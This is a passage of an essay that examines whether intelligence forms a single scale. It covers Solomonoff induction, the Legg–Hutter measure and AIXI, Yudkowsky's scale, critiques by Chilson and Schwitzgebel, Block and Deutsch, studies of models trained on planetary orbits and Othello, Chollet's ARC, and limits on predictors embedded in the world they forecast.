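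Every computable predictor fails to learn some computable pattern. Solomonoff's average over all computable hypotheses learns all of them, so it cannot itself be computable. The hypotheses are difficult to collect because some programs get stuck and stop producing probabilities, and no program can reliably tell which ones will.

Around 1970 the mathematician Leonid Levin developed a version that includes the stuck programs. A computer can list this larger class, which also contains its own average. A computer can also approximate the probability that this average gives to any string, with estimates that start too low and never get less accurate. But a forecast of the next bit is the ratio of two such probabilities, and Sterkenburg shows that approximations to the ratio can get worse before they get better. Anyone who needs a forecast by a given time must therefore stop the calculation before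 it is exact. If a program decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it.

### Powerful predictors are complicated

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. A program can generate such a sequence by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each prediction, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor itself. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a complexity of n bits must therefore have a complexity of roughly n bits. The proof applies even to predictors with unlimited data and computing time.

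A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences, though not every sequence of that complexity. For example, one that always predicts 0 will be wrong about half the time on a million random bits, but if endless zeros follow, it will be right from then on. Legg adds that, beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what can be proved about what a predictor can learn.

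No computable predictor is the best, which fits the rationalist claim that the scale continues far above us. Given any predictor, we can build another that follows the program for the sequence that defeats the first, and returns to the old predictor for good if that program makes an error. The new predictor learns every sequence the old one learned, plus the one that defeated it. But the theorem also means that nobody will find a short formula for predicting well in general. A better predictor has to contain more information, which somebody or something has to supply.

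Yudkowsky argues in a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that limits of this kind are "not very limiting" in practice. His example is the Busy Beaver sequence, which records the longest time that a program of each size can run before halting. A program of a given complexity can predict only so much of this sequence, but he points out that even a civilisation spanning a galaxy probably couldn't predict it very far. His argument seems right for most of what people want to forecast, such as storms, whose course doesn't depend on the forecast.

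### Whose simplicity?

The weights in Solomonoff induction depend on the programming language used to measure program length (strictly, on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program). Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers a string of ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros for ever takes two lines, and one that prints ten zeros followed by ones takes several more. But somebody could design a language in which "ten zeros, then ones" is a basic command and endless zeros need a longer program. A predictor based on that language would expect the eleventh bit to be 1.

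Defenders reply that such differences matter little in the long run. A program can translate one language into the other, so changing languages lengthens any hypothesis by at most the length of the translator. If the translators are 1,000 bits long, the two predictors' total losses can differ by only about 1,000 bits, and with enough data their forecasts almost surely converge. That difference is negligible over a trillion forecasts of a webcam's next frame, but it could be as large as a predictor's entire loss over a handful of forecasts about something unprecedented.

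Defenders answer the complaint that nobody can compute the ideal by saying that we can approximate it, for instance by limiting the time spent searching for short programs. Neth's dilemma is that relying on approximations undermines the reply about convergence. Putnam's argument implies that each computable approximation gives zero probability to some computable sequence, and different approximations may exclude different ones. Two predictors that disagree about what is impossible may never converge, like the two observers who were each certain of a different chance of heads.

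Shared evidence can even drive such approximations towards complete disagreement. We could require all approximations to exclude the same sequences, but that would assume something about the world besides its computability, and Solomonoff induction was supposed to need no such further assumption.

### Can an ideal that nobody can run be useful?

Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. He also doubts that Solomonoff induction offers any guidance as an ideal. Any computable method, however poor, counts as an approximation to it under some choice of universal machine and time limit, so the advice to approximate it rules out no computable method. The theorems about convergence and regret require every computable hypothesis to start with some weight, but they don't require simpler ones to start with more, so the preference for simplicity matters less than its admirers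 suppose. That leaves the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, and Sterkenburg questions whether so much mathematics was needed to reach it.

I think the strongest reply gives up the infinite pool.

The bound on regret also holds for small pools. An average over 1,024 forecasters with equal starting weights is easy to compute, and its total log loss never exceeds the best forecaster's by more than 10 bits. Putnam's argument does not undermine this bound, because the average only has to predict nearly as well as the best forecaster in the pool and need not belong to the pool.

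Logical induction, an algorithm that MIRI researchers published in 2016, is still measured against a vast range of rivals, but by a weaker standard. It gives probabilities to mathematical statements, such as claims about the quadrillionth digit of pi, before it has had time to work them out. It treats these probabilities as prices for bets and sets them so that no bettor with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. The algorithm is computable, so Putnam's recipe still produces a sequence that it cannot predict. It is also far too slow to use, and its guarantee applies only in the long run, so its probabilities on any particular day may be bad. Still, it gives a precise meaning to reasoning well with limited computing power, which Solomonoff induction does not.

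Neither reply restores a unique predictor at the top of the scale, but we can still compare two real predictors by giving them the same questions and adding up their losses.

### Adding up performance

Legg and Hutter extended the ideal from prediction to action. In their framework, an agent sends actions to an environment, which returns observations and rewards. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent wins both coins if it guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

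They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and measure it with a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every computable environment and uses Solomonoff's weights.

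This measure expresses the rationalists' single scale of intelligence as a formula. Deep Blue scores very low on it, because it plays chess superbly but fails at almost everything else. A program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward scores higher. It does better still if it remembers two steps back, since it can then learn to alternate between two actions when that brings more reward. If it also plans two steps ahead, it will climb a playground slide for the reward of sliding down. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, has the highest possible score. It predicts by Solomonoff induction and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes the measure as spanning "simple adaptive agents right up to super intelligent agents like AIXI".

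However, the order of agents on this scale depends on the weights. Suppose there are only three environments: a blinking light, a maze and a market. In one language their shortest programs take one, two and three bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. In another language the market takes one bit and the light takes three, so their weights are swapped.

| | Reward from the light | Reward from the maze | Reward from the market | Score if the light is simplest | Score if the market is simplest |
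|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.575 | 0.313 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.463 | 0.650 |

Agent A is more intelligent in the first language and Agent B in the second, though neither has changed in any way.

Critics have also questioned whether simple environments deserve so much weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of Earth. A system built for driving would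 do much better on our roads and worse in environments unrelated to driving.

No one can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can compute K. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the definition as unsuitable for testing real agents directly and offers a computable substitute.

### A perfect agent that does nothing

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved a more extreme result than the reversal in the table. They constructed a universal machine that makes AIXI believe it will probably go to "hell", meaning it will never receive reward again, if it departs from a particular policy. The policy can be any computable one, as long as AIXI expects it to keep bringing in some reward. AIXI therefore never departs from the policy and never discovers that doing so wouldn't lead to hell. Measured with an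 ordinary machine, such an AIXI can score close to the lowest possible intelligence. For any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is also a machine that gives it nearly the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Pure prediction depends less on the choice of universal machine than choosing actions does. Changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors to Solomonoff's predictor, because it receives the next bit whatever it predicted. An agent, however, observes only the results of the actions it takes. Even an AIXI that is deterred from trying other actions learns to forecast the rewards of its own policy correctly, but it can stay wrong forever about what those other actions would lead to. An ideal predictor is therefore easier to define than an ideal agent, and the rationalist account needs both.

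Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to define one by considering how easily universal machines can simulate each other, but his method had no solution. We could instead call a machine natural if it has a short translation to some accepted reference machine, but we would then have to choose the reference machine.

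*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that giving AIXI a reason to explore eases the problem. Leike and Hutter say the same, but add that the best-known version of this remedy requires the agent to try actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the mathematical standard by falling into a trap where every action earns almost no reward, since whatever it does there is as good as any alternative.

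### Mouse, chimp, "village idiot", Einstein

Yudkowsky's own definition of intelligence, which doesn't use universal machines, is optimization power relative to the resources used (*Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, 2008). The 2013 paper builds up this definition in three steps. Optimization means steering toward a target among the possible outcomes, and a narrower target takes more optimization. "Cross-domain" distinguishes humans from bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams, because a human engineer can learn from both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" distinguishes human engineers from natural selection, which also produces designs for many domains but takes far longer.

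*Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, an essay on Facing the Intelligence Explosion, makes the rationalist reply to Patel's Stalin example more definite by dividing an agent's optimization power by the resources it uses. The division works only if power grows in proportion to resources, and it often doesn't. In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky observes that chess programs need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in rating. If we double a program's hardware, its rating rises only a little, so the division makes the same program look little more than half as intelligent. We could compare programs at equal resources instead, but one might win on a phone and another on a supercomputer. Yudkowsky did not rely much on the definition, and thought it might be wiser, when discussing superintelligence, to say that intelligence is "that sort of smartish stuff coming out of brains".

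Yudkowsky's best-known picture of the scale, in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), is a long line with no units. A mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all stand near the left end, with the two humans almost touching, and the line continues far to the right. It replaces the scale most people have in mind, which runs from the village idiot to Einstein. He argues that the two humans belong close together because all humans have the same brain parts in much the same arrangement, whereas chimpanzee brains differ from ours far more. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a 2006 conference, he said that Einstein should be way off on the right.

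They may have been measuring different things. Yudkowsky's argument is about the distance between brain designs, and a small difference in design can make a large difference to what a mind achieves. Einstein's brain had the same parts as anybody else's, but very few people could have produced general relativity. The diagram includes no rule for converting distance in design into distance in achievement.

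Yudkowsky has a better argument that the line continues past Einstein. Human brains evolved for tasks like hunting deer and arguing over food, and they struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were close to the best possible design for physics. He admits that his sense of what lies beyond Einstein owes much to science fiction, and that relying on it is a fallacy. The argument from evolution gives us good reason to expect that better minds are possible, but not that they are as far above us as the drawing suggests.

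### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But there are many possible goals and environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to list and weigh them. One choice of list and weights might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible choice would give it a very different number. Leike and Hutter's theorems support this view, at least when the list includes every computable environment.

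Chilson and Schwitzgebel think taking humans as the standard hides this problem. We seem general because we judge ourselves on tasks that suit us. Most of our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and we cannot sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads. A dolphin could call us narrow because we perform poorly in its surroundings, and that would be as fair as our calling a chess program narrow.

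They call human minds "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI's strengths and errors differ from ours. For example, researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier will mislabel it. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 found that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people could not see, although critics had taken the mislabeling as proof that the classifiers understood nothing. Humans have comparable weaknesses, such as optical illusions, and we don't conclude from these that we lack general intelligence.

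Some rationalists have had similar doubts. The post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* presents a hypothetical in which social, spatial and scientific intelligence are separate, each scored from 0 to 100. A mind might score 0, 42 and 98. How hard such a mind is to build and how powerful it is would depend on the combination of scores, and no single number would capture both.

This does less damage to the single scale if abilities rise together, because most reasonable weightings will then give similar rankings and a single number will lose little information. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who holds that human abilities are largely separate. Legg and Hutter quote another psychologist, Arthur Jensen, who calls intelligence "a general factor that runs through all types of performance". Even if Jensen is right about people, the same pattern need not hold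 for machines, so an AI's IQ score reveals little about its other abilities.

Their list of AI's weaknesses, which includes manual dexterity and interpreting everyday scenes, will date quickly. They also make a more lasting prediction, that humans will probably keep some advantages as long as our minds and AI systems are built differently. If so, AI will become superhuman in many respects without becoming superintelligent in the usual sense.

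### Ahead on every dimension

A rationalist can give up the single scale and keep the idea of superintelligence. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This definition requires comparing performance in each domain, but not adding the domains together. Suppose a third agent, added to the two in the table, earns 0.95 from the light, 0.7 from the maze and 0.95 from the market. It beats both of them in every environment, so it ranks above them whatever weights we choose.

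Bostrom's phrase "of interest" is essential. Leike and Hutter proved that across all computable environments, no agent is at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards exactly the choice it makes and punishes every other choice. For example, humans might beat any superintelligence at a game that rewards only the mistakes a typical human would make. We therefore have to limit the comparison to tasks that people care about, such as science, engineering, persuasion and war. Humans choose which tasks to include, but that is reasonable if the question is what will happen to humans.

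Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection then becomes a factual disagreement about whether AI will overtake us in all those domains or only in most of them. Their paper does not show that AI can't overtake us in all of them. But the rationalists cannot use this reply to support the claim that a superintelligence would stand to us as we stand to chimpanzees, because being ahead in every domain puts one mind above another without establishing how far above. We would have to measure the lead separately in each domain, in units that suit the task, such as bits of log loss for a forecaster or rating points for a chess player.

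## Is predicting well the same as understanding?

Nobody can run Solomonoff's ideal predictor, but companies have built very good predictors of text. To make a language model, developers first show it passages from an enormous collection of writing. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the developers adjust it to lower its log loss on the token that came next. They don't teach it grammar, geography or arithmetic separately. Models trained this way nevertheless learned to translate, write computer programs and pass professional exams, which is the best evidence for the rationalist picture.

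### How guessing words can teach arithmetic

Suppose a text reads "3,417 × 286 =" and the next six digits are 977262. A model that gives every six-digit string equal probability loses about 20 bits on those digits, while one that can multiply loses almost nothing. A model could memorise the products of small numbers, but there are nearly 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and most of their products have never appeared in print. Past a certain point, a model can lower its loss on arithmetic only by calculating the answers. Similarly, the written record of a chess game lists only the moves, but each move depends on the position of the pieces. To predict such texts well, a model has to work out something about whatever produced them.

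But the model can predict part of the answer without doing the full multiplication. Since 7 × 6 = 42, the answer must end in 2, and learning only this trick lowers the loss by 3.3 of the 20 bits. Rounding the numbers to 3,400 and 290 gives the first digit and lowers the loss by about as much again. Training reinforces such tricks as well as real multiplication, because both lower the loss.

In 2021, the Google researcher Agüera y Arcas spent many nights chatting with LaMDA, a model trained on internet text to predict the next word, which also did well on a range of aptitude tests. In *What is Intelligence?* (2025), he writes that nobody had expected such training to produce a real AI. That is slightly too strong, because Mahoney (1999) had argued in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* that compressing text as well as possible is harder than passing for human in Turing's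 imitation game. Compression and prediction are nearly the same task, since an encoding scheme can use a model's predictions to compress a text into a file whose length in bits almost exactly equals the model's total log loss on that text.

Agüera y Arcas argues that intelligence is the same thing as prediction, rather than a side effect of solving it. His reasoning is functionalist, which means he identifies a thing by what it does. On this view, an artificial kidney made of carbon nanotubes is a kidney if it does a kidney's work. Likewise, he thinks that if a machine passes every test of intelligence scientists can devise, they have no scientific grounds for calling its intelligence a mere imitation.

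He also makes an argument about generality in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, the book's last chapter. He points out that a powerful enough image-compression program would have to learn to read, because guessing how sentences continue would help it compress pictures of newspapers. A language model can also pick up a new task from a description or a few examples in its prompt, so it isn't limited to tasks that somebody chose beforehand.

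However, the preface, which Antikythera also hosts, defines intelligence as "the ability to model, predict, and influence one's future". The rationalists call influencing the future "steering", so this definition is closer to theirs than the slogan that intelligence is prediction would suggest.

### What developers added

After next-token training, developers now also train language models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, something grades the result, and the developers' software makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Much of the recent gain in reasoning and in carrying out long tasks came from this stage. In its 2025 report on the R1 models, the Chinese company DeepSeek described applying reinforcement learning to a model fresh from next-token training. The model's success rate on an American high-school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to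 over 70%.

The two kinds of training can favor opposite behavior. Suppose that 30% of the people who answer a question online get it right. A perfect predictor of their answers gives the right one a probability of 30% and loses 0.88 bits on average. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 99% loses about 4.7 bits, because it is bad at predicting what people write. But if the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the first model averages 0.30 and the second averages 0.99. This reward ruined the weather forecasts because it encouraged exaggeration, but here developers want the model to commit to the best answer.

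After reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities describe what the model will do, rather than forecast what somebody wrote. This fits the rationalist view, which always paired prediction with steering, better than the view that intelligence is only prediction. A defender of prediction can reply that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities the model learned in its first stage of training. Researchers still disagree about how far this is true.

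### A machine with every answer written down

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that could hold a sensible conversation for an hour without any intelligence. Two people can type only a finite number of conversations in that time. A vast team of programmers lists every one in which the second speaker's replies make sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with it and prints the second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with all three sentences and prints the fourth.

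Such a machine would pass for human, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its replies belongs to its programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who sees only the moves will think he is a genius. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it. This seems to contradict the rationalist view that any device that does the work of intelligence is intelligent.

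The usual reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block estimates that it would have to store about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains why the size might matter. A table of conversations grows exponentially with their length. If a small, efficient program could talk equally well, the natural explanation for how it managed with so little storage would be that it has abstract concepts and can learn and reason. On this view, efficiency is part of the definition of intelligence. Aaronson finds the idea extremely interesting but declines to take a side.

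Block foresaw this reply and says that anyone who requires a machine to be efficient has already conceded his point, because efficiency is a condition on the machine's inner workings. He also asks what the condition means. If a machine only has to postpone the exponential explosion for long enough, some clever version of his table might qualify. But if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, humans might fail, because our brains may also use methods that would fail on longer tasks.

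Rationalists can make this concession without giving up much, because Yudkowsky's definition already divides optimization power by the resources used. Treating efficiency as a matter of degree also removes most of the force of Block's dilemma. A lookup table with 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries is a vastly more wasteful way to hold a conversation than a brain, even if both would eventually fail as conversations got longer.

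Block's second machine is harder to dismiss on these grounds. It calculates the path of every particle in a person's body and moves a robot accordingly. To continue for another year, it only has to keep solving the same equations. Block thinks this machine is unintelligent too, but the example is less convincing than the table, because the machine works out its replies from a complete model of a thinking brain.

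Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's argument at an earlier step. It holds that the table's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is right, Block's example gives us no reason to look inside a machine.

### An oracle that explains nothing

The physicist David Deutsch (1996), in *The Theory of Everything*, imagines that an alien gives us an oracle that can predict the result of any experiment but never explains one. If we enter the design of a spaceship, the oracle will tell us whether it explodes on take-off. It will not tell us how to prevent the explosion, and it could not have designed the ship. Deutsch concludes that the oracle would replace laboratories and test flights, but not theories. He adds that the physical world is already such an oracle, since it gives us the result of any experiment we perform.

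Testing spaceship designs on the oracle until one works is impractical, because a design with only 1,000 yes-or-no choices has about 10³⁰¹ versions, too many to test even at a trillion a second. Someone has to pick out the promising ones, and explanations help. An engineer who knows that a ship exploded because a fuel pump overheated can concentrate on the few choices that affect the pump. Explanations also save scientists from testing hopeless theories. Deutsch's example is the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold. It makes a clear prediction, but nobody bothers to test it because it doesn't explain how the grass would work.

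A cleverer user could describe to the oracle an experiment in which a thousand engineers spend fifty years designing a spaceship, and ask what their final report will contain. If the oracle can predict every experiment, it will print the design, along with the engineers' explanation of why it works. Deutsch's partial answer is that many experiments would be too complicated to describe to the oracle, and this one certainly would be. Still, people now do a weaker version of this every day when they ask a language model what an expert would write.

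The oracle is therefore a poor example of prediction without understanding, since some of the things it can predict are explanations. Deutsch's stronger example is someone who has memorised a formula for the positions of the planets. This person can predict the positions indefinitely, but understands the planets' motion no better than someone who has memorised a list. A rationalist would ask them about the tides or a falling apple. The formula doesn't apply to these, but a theory of gravity explains them as well as the planets, so someone with the theory predicts better across a wide enough range of questions.

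### Planets without gravity

A model trained only on the planets does not necessarily learn the theory. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They trained a language-model architecture with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict the next position on a grid whose squares were about two million kilometres wide. On solar systems outside its training data, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

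Johannes Kepler could also predict the motion of planets accurately in the seventeenth century, by treating each orbit as an ellipse. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their model had learned Newton's mechanics. They reasoned that if it had, it should be able to learn forces from a few examples, much as a physicist can use a known law to draw conclusions from little data.

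The researchers gave the model the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system and trained it further to predict the rest, which it did badly. A very simple method, which looked up the two most similar examples, predicted the forces well when given the planets' true masses, positions and velocities, so the examples contained enough information.

The researchers then trained the model to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is a mass, so the force did not depend on distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned rules of thumb instead of a single law.

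They found something similar in models trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. About 90% of the models' top predictions were legal moves. When the researchers trained one model further to draw the board, its drawing was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The model had kept as much of the position as it needed to predict the next move.

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues reported that they could recover the state of an Othello board from the internal activity of a model trained only on moves, and Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found a rough map of the world in the internal activity of language models. These results are compatible with those of Vafa and colleagues, who point out that a model may contain information about the board without relying on it when it learns a new task. So the 2023 studies show that next-token training can produce a model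 of the world, but not that it does so reliably.

The planetary test is also weaker than it looks. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another and calculated each path by solving Kepler's equation, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. A model that used Newton's law could not have made better forecasts than one that used only Kepler's laws, and training penalises a model for missing a law only when that leads to wrong predictions. In the real solar system, Newton's law can improve forecasts. Clairaut needed it to work out how Jupiter and Saturn would delay Halley's comet.

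*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the model's failure to its inaccurate representation of positions. The model treated each interval on the grid as a separate word and had to learn from data that neighbouring intervals were close together. A circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud in its internal representation, which made it hard to calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

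They therefore trained new models on exact coordinates, and added small random errors to the past positions so the models learned to recover from mistakes. They also varied how many past positions a model could see. The scores below measure how accurately they could read the force, or the shape of the ellipse, from the model's internal activity, where 1 is perfect.

| Past positions the model could see | Score for force | Score for shape of ellipse | Accuracy of long forecasts |
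|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | lower |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | higher |

A model given only two of a planet's positions cannot reliably fit an ellipse, but it can calculate the force and use it to predict the next position. A model given a hundred positions fits an ellipse and follows the curve. The second method predicted better because it was less sensitive to errors. Anyone who chose between these models by their forecasts would therefore have picked the one with the poorer understanding of gravity.

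Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for understanding. They expect the model that calculates forces to do better in situations unlike its training, but they call this speculation and did not test it. For their remedy, they chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two. A scientist looking for an unknown law would not have that hint.

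### Skill and the speed of learning

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) bases its definition of intelligence on unfamiliar situations. Chollet argues that skill alone is no sign of intelligence, because developers can produce any level of skill at a known task by programming in the relevant knowledge or supplying unlimited practice. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how different the test is from the practice.

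He measures this last difference by the length of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that can drive well in any weather is 1,000 bits long, and a learner has practised only in sunshine. The shortest program that would have handled every practice drive perfectly contains nothing about snow. If turning it into an all-weather program takes another 200 bits, the difficulty of the test is 200/1,000, or 0.2. If the practice program works in any weather, the difficulty is zero, and the test requires no generalization.

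This casts doubt on the idea that understanding is just compression. The best summary of past data leaves out anything not needed to reproduce that data, and some of what it leaves out may be needed later. Solomonoff induction partly avoids this problem because it also uses hypotheses longer than the shortest one, though it gives them less weight.

Log loss can also measure how quickly a system learns, if we start counting at the first question. Suppose two models face 10,000 yes-or-no questions of a new kind, and each loses one bit per question until it has mastered them. One needs 10 questions and the other 1,000. They score equally well on the last 5,000 questions, but overall the first loses 10 bits and the second 1,000. Chollet's complaint therefore applies to scores taken after training, which are the ones developers usually advertise. A developer could still achieve a low loss by programming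 in the answers, though a contest could penalise this by adding the program's length to the loss.

Chollet also designed ARC-AGI, a test made of visual puzzles that are easy for people but hard to solve by memory or brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition on the test's second version solved 24% of the private puzzles. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this figure is out of date. The paper also warns that the test may measure a knack for one kind of puzzle. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), systems with similar accuracy on these puzzles differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, which an ordinary table of scores would not show.

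Chollet's argument weakens the rationalist account less than it may seem. He rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all minds on one absolute scale, and thinks intelligence has meaning only relative to some range of tasks. But he sees no reason to assume that humans learn as efficiently as anything could, and he accepts that machines might exceed us in both efficiency and range. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. A system that needed a million examples to learn anything new would cope badly with a situation that happens only once.

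### Do proofs count?

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AlphaProof solved three and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the fourth. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By 2026 AI models were also proving theorems that nobody had proved before.

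AlphaProof could not have looked up its answers, because the problems were new. A model also cannot look up the proof of a theorem that nobody has proved. Trying every possibility is an implausible explanation for such results too, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, as the number of possible conversations does. These results therefore count against the suspicion that language models are just enormous versions of Block's table.

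Success at proving theorems does not show that intelligence is prediction, because a proof is hardly a forecast. Mathematicians are often confident of a conjecture long before anyone proves it. Someone who has given a conjecture a 95% chance loses only 0.07 bits if it is true, so a proof can improve her score by no more than that. Finding a proof is closer to steering, since it means choosing a long series of steps that leads to a particular statement. Prediction may help to decide which step to try, but the result is a proof only if every step is valid.

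Lean's role here is much like that of Deutsch's oracle. It can check whether a proposed proof works, but it does not suggest one. Deutsch expected the work of suggesting to depend on human explanations, but here a machine did much of it. He could still answer that a proof may show that a theorem is true without explaining why. People also had to translate the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, so AlphaProof did not work entirely alone.

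## Can a mind inside the world predict that world?

A forecaster is part of the world she is trying to predict, so her forecast can affect the outcome, although a forecast of rain does not affect the rain. A published poll can change how people vote, and a warning that a bank will fail can make its customers withdraw their money. Several philosophers and mathematicians have concluded that nothing inside the universe could predict the entire future the way Laplace's intellect does, even if the universe were deterministic and the predictor knew every law of nature.

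### A lamp that defeats every announcement

Suppose a lamp has two buttons, marked "on" and "off". At 11 a.m. a predictor must press one of them to announce whether the lamp will be on at noon. Pressing "on" keeps the lamp off, and pressing "off" switches it on, so the announcement will be false whichever button the predictor presses. Philosophers call such a machine a counterpredictive device.

Anyone who sees which button the predictor presses can say what the lamp will do, because the lamp isn't random and has no free will. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) reduces the problem to simple algebra. If P is the prediction and A is what the lamp does, a correct prediction requires P = A. But the wiring makes A = not-P, so the predictor would need P = not-P, which has no solution.

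Learning more about the wiring does not help the predictor announce the lamp's state correctly. Suppose everyone knows that this predictor presses "off" whenever it cannot find a right answer. Then everyone, including the predictor, can work out that the lamp will be on at noon. The predictor can write "on" on a slip of paper, hide it and be right. But if it pressed the "on" button instead of "off", the lamp would stay off.

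Thinking faster doesn't help either. Some philosophers in the 1960s and 1970s treated the problem as a race between the predictor's calculations and the device's. A predictor could win by waiting until the device had no time left to react, but Rummens and Cuypers object that this would hardly count as a prediction. They therefore require the prediction to be made a fixed time, such as an hour, before the event.

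Keeping a prediction secret from the device protects it only if the device cannot work it out. In a version that the philosopher Michael Scriven published in 1965, the device has the same information and reasoning ability as the predictor, so it calculates the prediction itself and does the opposite. Someone who stole a copy of a forecasting program could defeat its owner in the same way, by running the copy and then acting against its prediction.

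### Predicting from inside and from outside

Rummens and Cuypers distinguish external predictability from embedded predictability. A universe is externally predictable if an observer outside it could calculate everything that will happen from its laws and starting state. It has embedded predictability if some part of it could do the same. They argue that determinism guarantees only external predictability.

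An outside observer would calculate that the predictor will press "off" and that the lamp will therefore come on. Her prediction is not an event in the universe, so she can make it match whatever the lamp does. But the laws fix both the inside predictor's announcement and the lamp's response, and nothing guarantees that the two will agree.

The forecast and the outcome often do agree. An astronomer's computer exerts a gravitational pull on Jupiter, but one so weak that she can ignore it when she predicts the planet's position. And if the electrician rewires the lamp to do whatever the predictor announces, either announcement will come true. Whether an embedded predictor can succeed therefore depends on how the outcome responds to the forecast.

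Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks what would happen if Laplace's intellect had to announce its prediction to a device built to do the opposite. In a deterministic world, an intellect that knew the laws and the complete state of the universe at some past time should predict correctly, yet the device would prove it wrong. Ismael's solution is that nobody inside the universe could know the complete state.

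In Newton's physics, a predictor has to know that its list of objects is complete, because one more object could change the result, and further searching can't establish that nothing is missing. Relativity gives a clearer example. Suppose a star twelve light-hours away flares up at noon on Monday. Its light reaches the lamp at midnight and could affect what the lamp does on Tuesday, but nobody beside the lamp at noon could have received any sign of the flare. Such influences are always on their way, so the information available before an event is never quite enough to determine it.

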